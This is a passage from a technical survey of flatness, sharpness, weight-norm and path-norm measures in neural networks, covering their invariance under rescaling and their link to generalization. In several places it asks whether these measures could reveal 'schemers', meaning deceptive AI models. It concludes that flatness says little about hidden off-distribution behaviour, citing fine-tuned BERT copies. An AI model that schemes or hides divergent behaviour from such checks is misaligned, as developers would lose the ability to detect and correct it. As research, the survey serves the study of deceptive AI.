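| 0.01 | 200 | (10, 0.1), after one step | 100.01 |
| 0.03 | 66.7 | about (2.7, 0.37) | about 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | nowhere; the weights diverge | none |

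At η = 0.03 the output swings more and more widely around its target for six steps. These swings remove about 70 percent of the imbalance, and the seventh step removes most of the rest. The run ends far below the limit of 66.7. At η = 0.1 the swings grow too fast, and after three steps the weights are near (−50, 59).

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, prove a general version for chains of any number of single weights. At each point of training, they consider the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. They show that, for a large set of starting points and step sizes, the sharpness of this minimum never rises. Training schedules usually begin with large steps and end with small ones. Once the steps are small, training roughly follows gradient flow, so the final sharpness depends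 on how long the large steps lasted.

Gradient descent becomes unpredictable near the largest usable step size. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derive that step size exactly for the loss ½(θ1θ2 − c)². Their formula gives 0.04 when c = 1 and training starts at (10, 0). Close to this value, arbitrarily small changes in the starting point can lead to minima with very different norm and sharpness. Liang and Montúfar conclude that gradient descent has no simple preference for balance, small norm or flatness at such step sizes. They also observed this sensitivity in deep ReLU networks on real data.

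Large networks often train close to the stability limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) studied training in which every step uses the whole dataset. The weights follow gradient flow closely until the largest eigenvalue reaches 2/η. Soon after, they leave that path, and the eigenvalue hovers near 2/η while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. The step size then influences the sharpness more than the initialization does.

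*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to language models, with qualifications. They replaced the loss around training checkpoints with its quadratic approximation and found the step size at which training on the approximation diverges. In runs with up to 787 million parameters, this was usually close to the step size in use. The match disappeared when the steps became small, as they do at the end of most schedules, or when the batches fell below a critical size. Every run also had directions of negative curvature, so these models were not strictly at minima, and the formulas for the two-weight network, which assume a minimum, are at best approximate for them.

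The relevant curvature also depends on the optimizer. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) define a generalized sharpness as the largest value of dᵀHd/‖d‖² over all directions d, where ‖·‖ is the norm the optimizer uses to choose its steps. For ordinary gradient descent, this is the largest eigenvalue of H. For several other methods, the generalized sharpness hovered near or slightly above 2/η, and in one of their experiments on CIFAR-10 the largest eigenvalue stayed well below 2/η. The limit is also weaker for these methods. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) notes that crossing it guarantees divergence only from starting points on one particular line, whereas ordinary gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point.

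Muon, an optimizer that developers increasingly use for language models, illustrates the difference. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, found that Muon remains stable above the threshold that bounds Adam, the most widely used optimizer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters using a version of Muon without momentum. The generalized sharpness still leveled off, but other signs that coincide in the simplest case of gradient descent did not appear together. For example, the loss stopped falling from one step to the next, but successive steps did not reverse direction.

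### What moves the weights along an orbit

The loss is constant along an orbit, so the gradient has no component in that direction. *Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) proves this for the symmetry that query and key matrices share. Any movement along an orbit must therefore come from something other than the exact gradient, and most training recipes contain several such sources.

Weight decay is the simplest way for training to single out one weight setting. The penalty (λ/2)(θ1² + θ2²) pulls each weight toward zero at rate λθ. Under gradient flow, the imbalance Q then follows dQ/dt = −2λQ, so it shrinks exponentially whatever the data. With c = 1, λ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, it halves about every 3,500 steps, and a run started at (10, 0) eventually reaches weights near 0.995. Enough weight decay therefore erases the effect of the initial imbalance, but how much is enough depends on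 the length of training, and many runs may stop before the effect is gone.

Gradient noise also reduces the imbalance, but more slowly. If the training labels contain random errors that change from step to step, r never settles at zero, and the factor 1 − η²r² keeps shrinking the imbalance. With η = 0.01 and a typical |r| of 0.5, the imbalance halves in about 28,000 steps. If the network fits every example exactly, all the gradients vanish and the imbalance stops shrinking.

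Normalization layers have a different effect. The length of the weights v before such a layer doesn't matter to the function, so the gradient is perpendicular to v, and by Pythagoras a step changes the squared length to

‖v‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Without weight decay, the length of the weight vector can only grow, which lowers the curvature. Training thus keeps moving toward flatter points on the orbit, though the function may barely change. With weight decay, the length tends toward a level where growth and shrinkage cancel, and that level depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ. Flatness in these directions therefore depends much more on the optimizer's settings than on the function.

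Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the limit where it uses only the current gradient, all weights move at the same speed. In the two-weight network with both weights positive, this preserves θ1 − θ2 instead of θ1² − θ2². Starting from (3, 0) with very small steps, gradient descent ends near (3.02, 0.33), with a trace of 9.2. This memoryless version of Adam ends near (3.30, 0.30), with a trace of 11.

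Noise makes the two methods differ further. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) analyzes how optimizers move along a connected set of minima over roughly 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. With label noise, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) drifts toward minima where the trace of the Hessian is low, while Adam drifts toward minima where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries is low.

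These two measures have the same minimizer on the hyperbola, but they disagree as soon as a unit has more inputs than outputs. Take a linear unit with 100 incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a, let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance one, and fix the function so that |a|·‖w‖ = 1. The trace is then 100a² + ‖w‖², and Adam's measure is 100|a| + ‖w‖. Each training recipe below prefers a different point on the same orbit:

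| Recipe | Preferred ‖w‖/\|a\| | Trace | Adam's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow from a small start, or weight decay | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| SGD with label noise | 10 | 20 | 34.8 |
| Adam with label noise | 100 | 101 | 20 |

A claim that training prefers flat minima must specify the measure of flatness. Here the setting that is flattest by Adam's measure has five times the smallest possible trace. Neither optimizer's preference is better in general. Li and colleagues found that Adam recovered a sparse target from less data than SGD, but did no better than SGD at factorizing matrices with deep linear networks.

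### Flatness and performance on new data

Even if a training recipe selects a definite point on each orbit, flatness at that point might be unrelated to how well the network does on new data. Čović and colleagues report some evidence of a relation from a small study on CIFAR-10. Within each optimizer, sharpness correlated with the gap between training and test performance, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.69. Like the large-batch result of Keskar and colleagues, this is a correlation across trained networks that compute different functions.

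A more direct test is to change the flatness while keeping the function fixed. In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) used symmetries to move the weights during training to flatter points with the same loss, then continued training. This had a negligible effect on validation loss, but moving the weights to points where the set of minima bends more sharply did improve generalization. If flatness along an orbit produced good generalization, moving to flatter points should have helped more than it did.

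Even if we compare only the flattest point on each orbit, flatness can fail to identify the networks that generalize. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) give a counterexample using a two-layer network with biases and the XOR problem, in which the label depends on whether two inputs of ±1 agree. Some of the flattest networks that fit the training data perfectly do badly on new data. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, attribute the counterexample to the discrete inputs. Each training example is a corner of the set of examples, so a hidden unit with a suitable bias can respond to that example alone.

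Vardhan and colleagues prove a positive result for a different kind of data. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on only a few directions in the input (a multi-index model). The network has two layers, no biases, and ReLU or a similar activation, where scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by a power of that factor. The number of training examples n equals the input dimension d, and there are at least as many hidden units, which means that many different networks fit the data exactly.

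They first remove the effect of rescaling by computing the smallest trace on each orbit. For ReLU, after scaling every unit's incoming weights to length one, it is proportional to

√d · (|a1| + … + |am|),

where a1 to am are the outgoing weights. Networks whose incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions can fit the training data but generalize badly. Even at the flattest points of their orbits, the trace is at least about √n times the lower bound for all fitting networks. The arbitrary sharpening that Dinh and colleagues describe remains possible, but arbitrary flattening does not.

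Their second theorem is stronger but needs more assumptions. If the labels are close to a sum of functions that each depend on one input direction, every network that fits the data with a trace within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes, with an error that shrinks as n grows. The label noise must have a standard deviation below roughly 1/√(mn), which is less than a thousandth of the signal for 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units. With more noise, all networks that fit the data become about as sharp as the ones that generalize badly.

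The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Vardhan and colleagues fixed random incoming weights and used a convex solver to find the flattest outgoing weights that fit 500 examples. When the labels came from a sum of five units, flatter solutions had lower test loss for every activation they tried. The link was weak for ReLU when the labels depended on one direction. There was no link when the labels depended on 50 directions, a case the theory doesn't cover.

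The result concerns the flattest point on each orbit, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach the flattest networks in this setting, so it doesn't complete the reply. A small balanced start gives a unit equal incoming and outgoing norms, which makes its trace about √d/2 times the smallest value on its orbit. With n = d, that factor is of the same order of magnitude as the gap between the flattest networks and the bad ones. Measuring sharpness where gradient flow stops could therefore miss the gap that the theorem establishes.

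### Dependence on the training recipe

The step-size limit rules out some functions as well as some weight settings. The trace of the two-weight network is never below 2c, so gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot settle on any function c·x with c above 10, whatever the initial weights. Rescaling the weights does not help, because the trace exceeds the limit even at the flattest point.

The cutoff still depends on the architecture. A network with a single weight, f(x) = θx, has a curvature of 1 for every c, so the same step size excludes no value of c. With three weights in a chain, the smallest trace is 3c^(4/3), and the cutoff falls to about 4.1. Gradient descent can therefore converge to the function 5x with one or two weights, but not with three.

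Flatness can therefore be evidence about what training favors only for a given architecture, initialization, optimizer and optimizer settings. Someone who argues that training disfavors schemers because their minima are sharp would have to specify all of these. They would also have to show that the schemer is sharper at the points this training setup reaches, or that even the flattest weights computing the same function have a sharpness above the stability limit.

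## Weight norm under rescaling

The two-weight network computes f(x) = x at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but its squared norm is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second, so the squared norm fails the orbit test. At every minimum of this network, the squared norm equals the trace of the Hessian, so it has the same lower limit, 2c.

Weights that feed a normalization layer have no such lower limit, because they can all shrink without any other weight having to grow. Their norm carries no information about the function.

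### The smallest norm over equivalent weights

The standard fix is to assign each function the smallest norm of any weights that compute it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro define complexity this way in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015). For the two-weight network, the smallest squared norm is 2|c| by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, and it is reached when the two weights have the same absolute value. The function x gets the value 2 and 5x gets 10, whichever weights compute them.

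The same inequality works for each hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network. Let w be the unit's incoming weights and a its outgoing weight. Rescaling by α changes the unit's squared norm to α²‖w‖² + a²/α², which is at least 2|a|·‖w‖ and reaches that value when the two terms are equal. The smallest squared norm on the orbit is therefore

2(|a1|·‖w1‖ + … + |am|·‖wm‖).

If we scale every unit's incoming weights to length one, this becomes twice the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. So penalizing the squares of all the weights has the same effect as penalizing the absolute values of the last layer's weights, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) describes this equivalence for infinitely wide networks.

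The smallest Hessian trace that Vardhan and colleagues computed for Gaussian inputs is proportional to the same sum, so for two-layer ReLU networks of the same input size, the smallest norm and the smallest trace rank networks in nearly the same order. This agreement does not hold for squared ReLU. A squared ReLU unit with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as eight copies of it that each have an outgoing weight of 1/8, but replacing the unit with these copies doubles the smallest norm and halves the smallest trace.

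No rescaling or permutation turns the single unit into the eight copies. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), Dong and Cheng exclude such cases, where several units' incoming weights point in the same direction, from their analysis. For ordinary ReLU, two units that partly cancel are enough to make the smallest norm on an orbit larger than the function requires. The network 6·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x) computes ReLU(x), and the smallest squared norm on its orbit is 22, but a single unit computes the same function with a squared norm of 2.

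Neyshabur and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it takes the minimum over all weights that compute the function, whichever orbit they are on. Minimizing over rescalings alone is much easier but gives only an upper bound on that minimum. Neither version works for weights that feed a normalization layer. Whatever function the network computes, these weights can shrink toward zero without changing it, so they add nothing to the minimum. A network in which every layer feeds a normalization layer would therefore fail the discrimination test.

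### Query and key matrices

Attention heads have a larger symmetry, since one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the query matrix Q and the key matrix K. In the original design, the scores depend only on the product KᵀQ. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald use a classical inequality for such products in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024):

½(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²) ≥ ‖KᵀQ‖∗.

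On the left, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. On the right is the nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The inequality follows from writing the product as USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V have perpendicular columns of length one. The nuclear norm is then the inner product of KU and QV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖K‖·‖Q‖, which is at most the average of ‖K‖² and ‖Q‖². Equality holds when QQᵀ = KKᵀ, and some inserted matrix always achieves this. If both matrices have a single entry, the minimum is |c|, half the minimum for the two-weight network.

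Kobayashi and colleagues prove that QQᵀ = KKᵀ at every stationary point of a loss with a squared-norm penalty. Under gradient flow with this penalty, the gap between the two sides of the inequality closes exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded, but it need not close without the penalty. Weight decay removes the imbalance in the two-weight network in a similar way.

They also examined LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with weight decay. In every layer, half the sum of the squared norms almost equaled the nuclear norm, so training had brought these matrices close to their smallest possible norm. Because LLaMA 2 uses rotary position encoding, fewer matrices can be inserted and the scores depend on more than KᵀQ. The nuclear norm is therefore only a lower bound on the smallest norm here, but weights that nearly reach a lower bound must also be near the minimum.

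A nuclear norm penalty favors different functions than a squared norm penalty. Suppose a linear network has to learn a matrix with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and weight decay has strength 0.4. If the network stores the matrix as a product of two others, weight decay penalizes the nuclear norm. This subtracts 0.4 from each singular value, stopping at zero, and leaves 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the network stores the matrix directly, weight decay penalizes the squared norm, which divides each value by 1.4, so all five stay nonzero. Weight decay therefore favors low-rank matrices (those with few nonzero singular values) only when the network uses the product form.

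It is less clear how strongly this affects real language models. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and measured what share of the singular values made up 95 percent of their sum. This share was noticeably lower with the common weight decay of 0.1 than with none. But Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that the same setting left the products nearly full rank in OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, but the product of the value and output matrices stayed close to full rank. A trained head can therefore have close to the smallest norm for its function even when that function is not low rank.

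### Path norms

Path norms are unchanged by rescaling and require no search over the orbit. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to one output. Multiply the weights along each path, and combine the products:

φp = (sum over all paths of |product of weights|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies its incoming weights by a number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, so the product of the weights along each path stays the same. The two-weight network has a single path, whose product is c, so its path norm is |c| for every p.

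*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) relates path norms to the minimum-norm repair. Each unit's incoming weights have a p-norm, and rescaling can change the largest of these norms in the network. The smallest value this maximum can reach, raised to the power of the number of layers, is the path norm. In the two-weight network, rescaling can reduce the larger weight to √c, so the path norm is (√c)² = c.

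The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but computing the norm takes only one pass through the network. The pass uses an input of all ones and replaces each weight with its absolute value to the power p. The norm is the p-th root of the sum of the outputs. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 784,000 paths, but the pass uses each of its 79,400 weights only once.

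Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues extend the definition to biases, skip connections and pooling in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023). They show that the one-pass formula fails for max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input, and that replacing the maximum with a sum fixes the formula. Their framework doesn't cover attention.

With p = 1, the path norm limits how fast the function can change, so if no input coordinate changes by more than δ, no output changes by more than φ1·δ. This limit can be loose because the norm adds absolute values and ignores cancellation. For example, 6·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x) has a path norm of 11, although its steepest slope is 1. Written as ReLU(x), the same function has a path norm of 1. The path norm can therefore have several values for one function, even though it passes the orbit test for rescaling and permutation.

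Gonon and colleagues also proved a generalization bound, an upper limit on how much worse the loss is on new data than on the training data, that is proportional to φ1. For ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the bound would be informative only if φ1 were below about 10, but φ1 was 1.3 × 10³⁰. Repeatedly removing small weights and retraining lowered it to about 10¹⁷, which was still far too large for the bound to be useful. The pruned networks were more accurate than the original for the first 11 of the 19 rounds, so good accuracy doesn't require a path norm as large as the original's.

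Their measurements also show how much depends on the exponent p. For three deeper networks of the same family, φ1 was too large for 32-bit arithmetic, and the other two versions ranked the networks in opposite orders:

| Network | φ2 | φ4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-101 | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The measures in both columns are invariant under rescaling, so invariance can't determine which network is simplest. Other invariant norms are possible. Zheng, Meng and colleagues argue in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) that the norm should count only a set of independent paths, because different paths share weights and their products are therefore not independent.

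### Bounds that allow for rescaling

Rescaling also affects PAC-Bayes bounds, which have given some of the tightest guarantees for neural networks. These bounds apply to weights drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The average error of the random weights on new data is at most their average training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution differs from a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data.

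For the two-weight network with a standard normal prior, an isotropic Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 has a KL divergence from the prior of 3.6 plus half the squared norm of its mean. The divergence is 4.6 when the mean is (1, 1) and 53.6 when it is (10, 0.1).

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues propose a fix in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025). Rescaling the networks in the cloud doesn't change the functions they compute, so the bound still holds with whichever rescaling gives the smallest divergence. For a Gaussian prior centered on zero, they prove that exactly one set of rescaling factors is best and that adjusting one hidden unit at a time converges to it. Expressing both distributions in terms of path products and the signs of the weights would give a divergence at least as small, but nobody can compute it for networks of realistic size, because products of Gaussian weights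 are not Gaussian and paths that share weights are not independent.

They tested the method on fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights for CIFAR-10. Choosing the best rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell below 1, which makes them informative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. These bounds clearly improve on the path-norm bound for ResNet-18, though they are for smaller networks and easier tasks.

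The repaired bound can still depend on where training stopped. Rescaling the cloud along with its center leaves the bound unchanged, but in their experiments Rouchouse and colleagues centered a round cloud on the trained weights. In the two-weight example, the best rescaling lowers the divergence at (10, 0.1) from 53.6 to 5.0 and leaves the divergence at (1, 1) at 4.6. The two still differ because a round cloud around (10, 0.1) changes θ2 by about as much as θ2 itself, and so contains a wider range of functions.

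Another kind of bound limits how much a network's outputs change when its weights change. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues derive one from path products in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024). Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, it doesn't vary under rescaling, and it is also tighter.

### What the smallest norm still depends on

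The smallest weight norm needed to compute a function depends on the architecture, even between architectures that can compute exactly the same functions. For example, one linear map of the plane might have singular values 3 and 0, and another 2 and 2. If a network stores the map as a single matrix, the squared norms are 9 and 8, so the second map counts as simpler. If it stores the map as a product of two matrices, the smallest squared norms are 6 and 8 (twice the nuclear norms), so the first map counts as simpler.

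A change of coordinates can also reverse a ranking, so the smallest norm fails the coordinate test. In the two-weight network, the function x has a smallest squared norm of 2 and the function 0.01x has 0.02. If we describe the positive weights by their logarithms and take the smallest squared norm of those, the value for c·x is (ln c)²/2, which is 0 for x and 10.6 for 0.01x.

Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by 10 raises its path norm tenfold without changing any predicted label. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) therefore compares norms relative to the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels. If only the predicted label matters, a model's norm is meaningful only after such a correction.

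Training also may not reach the smallest norm. LLaMA 2 came close in its attention layers, but gradient flow without weight decay keeps whatever imbalance it starts with. This imbalance also affects how a network learns. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues rescaled randomly chosen hidden units before training, typically by a factor of about 10. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent then did much worse on four image datasets, even though the rescaling left the starting function unchanged. Their method, which divides each weight's step by a factor computed from the paths through that weight, performed identically with and without the rescaling.

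The two-weight network shows why the starting point matters. Under gradient flow, the product θ1θ2 changes at the rate

−r(θ1² + θ2²),

where r is the error. With the same error, a network near (10, 0.1) therefore learns about 50 times as fast as one near (1, 1). *Path-conditioned training* (2026) studies the general form of this factor, the path kernel, and proposes choosing the rescaling that makes training behave as if it took its steps directly in the path products.

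## Sharpness measured relative to the size of the weights

The minimum at (10, 0.1) looks sharper than the one at (1, 1) because a step of fixed length changes a small weight by a larger percentage. The simplest fix is to let each weight change in proportion to its size. If both weights of the two-weight network may change by up to 10 percent, the output changes by at most 21 percent at every point on the hyperbola, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

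### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turned this idea into a measure called adaptive sharpness. For weights w, it is the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w) over all changes δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where δ/|w| divides each entry of δ by the absolute value of its weight. With ordinary length, the allowed changes fill an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of large weights. With the maximum norm they fill a box, much like the one Keskar and colleagues used, but without the added 1 that spoiled its invariance. (In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |w| for numerical stability, which brings back a little of the same problem.)

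The invariance follows from a substitution. Suppose that multiplying each weight wᵢ by a positive number aᵢ leaves the function unchanged for every setting of the weights, and let a∘w be the rescaled weights. Every change at a∘w has the form a∘δ for some δ, and a∘w + a∘δ = a∘(w + δ), which computes the same function as w + δ and so has the same loss. The relative size of the change is also the same, because aᵢ cancels in aᵢδᵢ/|aᵢwᵢ|. The changes allowed at w and a∘w therefore match one to one and produce the same losses, so the largest rise in loss is the same. If δ is random, with a standard deviation of ρ|wᵢ| for each weight, the average rise is invariant by the same substitution.

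With c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the ellipsoid version equals 0.0107 at every point of the hyperbola, the same value the fixed ball gave at (1, 1).

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, derive the form for small radii. It uses the matrix

H ∘ |w||w|ᵀ,

which multiplies the Hessian's entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. The average rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of this matrix. At a minimum, the worst rise is about ½ρ² times its largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, the Hessian has θ2² and θ1² on its diagonal and c elsewhere, and |w||w|ᵀ has θ1² and θ2² on its diagonal and c elsewhere. All four products equal c². With c = 1, both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the matrix of ones, with a trace of 2. The function 5x has a trace of 50, so the measure still distinguishes between functions.

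The same matrix appeared when we used the logarithms of the weights as coordinates, because a small step in log θ is a relative step in θ. At a minimum where no weight is zero, adaptive sharpness for small radii is ordinary sharpness in the logarithms of the weights' absolute values, so the fix works by choosing particular coordinates.

Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise in loss depends mainly on the slope. It is about ρ times the length of the gradient after each entry is multiplied by |wᵢ|. Developers often stop training large models well before the training loss reaches a minimum, so their worst-case scores at a small radius may measure slope more than curvature.

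### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for size one layer at a time. Their measure is

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H),

where w and H contain only the weights and second derivatives of one layer. A high value means a sharp minimum. Multiplying the layer by λ multiplies ‖w‖² by λ² and divides H by λ², so κ stays the same. In the two-weight network, κ is c² for each layer, and the two values add up to the trace of the adaptive Hessian.

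The two measures can respond differently to rescaling when a layer has several units. With two hidden units and no activation functions, f(x) = (a1w1 + a2w2)x. For the first layer, κ is (w1² + w2²)(a1² + a2²), which equals 4 when all four weights are 1. If we multiply w1 by 10 and divide a1 by 10, the function stays the same, but κ rises to about 102. The adaptive trace for that layer, w1²a1² + w2²a2², stays at 2. Petzka and colleagues point out this limitation of κ and define a version for single units, wᵀHw, where w is the vector of the unit's incoming weights. That version is invariant under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function.

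Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, use a later measure by Petzka and colleagues, known as relative flatness. It is the sum, over all units s and t of a layer, of

⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ),

where wₛ holds the incoming weights of unit s, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is an inner product, and Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to wₛ and wₜ. Despite the name, a high value again means a sharp minimum. For a layer with one unit, relative flatness equals κ. In the example with two units, it is (a1w1 + a2w2)², which stays at 4 while κ rises to 102.

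### Early results on small networks

Both measures did well in their first tests. Kwon and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate (dropout switches off random units during training), and compared sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. They used Kendall's rank correlation τ, the share of pairs of networks that sharpness and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness, which ordered about 59 percent of pairs correctly, and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness, which ordered about 82 percent correctly.

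Much of the improvement came from weight decay, which directly shrinks the weights. When only weight decay varied, τ was −0.30 for ordinary sharpness and 0.53 for adaptive sharpness. When only the dropout rate varied, adaptive sharpness did slightly worse, with a τ of −0.09 compared with 0.10 for ordinary sharpness.

Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four initialization schemes and four batch sizes, nine times each. In the last hidden layer, κ had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization gap. They then multiplied layers by random factors between 5 and 25 and compensated in other layers. The correlation for κ did not change, but the correlation for the Hessian alone became very weak.

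Kwon and colleagues also built a training method on their measure. At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Their variant, ASAM, scales the uphill move in proportion to the weights. This invariance doesn't always improve accuracy. *Rényi Sharpness* reports that ASAM beat SAM by 62.6 to 60.7 percent on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but lost by 88.8 to 89.4 percent when adapting a pretrained vision transformer to CIFAR-100.

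### What relative steps leave in place

Classifiers raise a problem unrelated to symmetry. They are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a network labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its output scores by a large number makes it more confident and drives both loss and curvature toward zero. Suppose the two-weight network must label x = 1 as positive and x = −1 as negative, with loss ln(1 + e^(−c)). The adaptive trace is 0.33 at c = 5 and 0.009 at c = 10, although both networks assign the same labels. The two networks compute different functions, so the measure still passes the orbit test, but if only the labels matter, its value is as arbitrary as the path norm's.

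Andriushchenko and colleagues use a correction known as logit normalization (logits are the output scores), which they credit to Tsuzuku and colleagues. For K classes, it divides the scores for each input by their standard deviation:

f̃(x) = f(x) / √( (1/K) · Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − mean of f(x))² ).

Multiplying all the scores by a constant now has no effect, but the correction also removes differences in confidence between inputs. With two classes, only the predicted class remains, because the normalized scores always differ by exactly 2. The loss then depends only on which examples the network gets right, and for small radii every network that gets them all right has a sharpness of zero.

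Relative steps also don't make sharpness invariant to symmetries that mix weights, such as those of attention. Suppose a query vector q and a key vector k give the score k·q, and the loss is ½(k·q − 1)². Applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves the score unchanged, but it can change the adaptive trace. At k = q = (1, 0), the adaptive trace is 2, and after a 45-degree rotation it is 1. In an attention head of size 128, a rotation that makes all the coordinates equal reduces it to 1/64. The ordinary trace is 2 in all these cases because rotations preserve lengths, so correcting for rescaling has introduced a dependence on rotation.

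Shifts cause a similar problem. Adding a constant to every bias before a softmax leaves the function unchanged but changes the size of the biases, and therefore the size of the steps allowed for them. Kwon and colleagues show that using steps of constant size for biases restores invariance to shifts. But the bias of a hidden ReLU unit scales with the unit's incoming weights, so it needs steps proportional to its size.

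Adaptive sharpness can also still change under a general change of coordinates. It doesn't depend on the units of the weights, because a percentage is the same in any unit, so recording θ1/10 and 10θ2 no longer reverses any ranking. But it does depend on where zero is. Suppose we store θ1 as its difference from 1, as some language models do for the scaling factors in their normalization layers. At (1, 1) the stored number is 0, so a percentage change leaves it at 0, and the adaptive trace is 1. At (10, 0.1) the stored number is 9 and the trace is 1.81.

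### Tests on large pretrained models

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness predicts performance in larger and more modern networks. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that at least the flattest models generalize well. They compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples. Their main measure was the largest rise in loss on batches of 256 examples when every weight can change by up to a small percentage. They computed it with and without logit normalization.

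The largest test used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. They differed in weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout and the learning rate in the final stage of training, and their test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. With each weight allowed to change by 0.2 percent, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Without logit normalization, the flattest models tended to have the highest test error. With normalization, the models formed two clusters by sharpness, one trained with dropout or a related technique and the other without, but the clusters did not differ clearly in test error. Models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet generalized much better than those trained from scratch, but were as sharp or sharper.

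They also tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. These were the base model and 71 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest ImageNet error. Flatter versions consistently did worse on three shifted test sets, which include drawings and unusually hard photographs.

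The third group is the most relevant to schemers, because its members behave alike on data like their training data and differ elsewhere. It consisted of 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed varied. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent on one set of sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as matching words. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so a developer could have learned almost nothing from a copy's flatness about whether it relied on such shortcuts.

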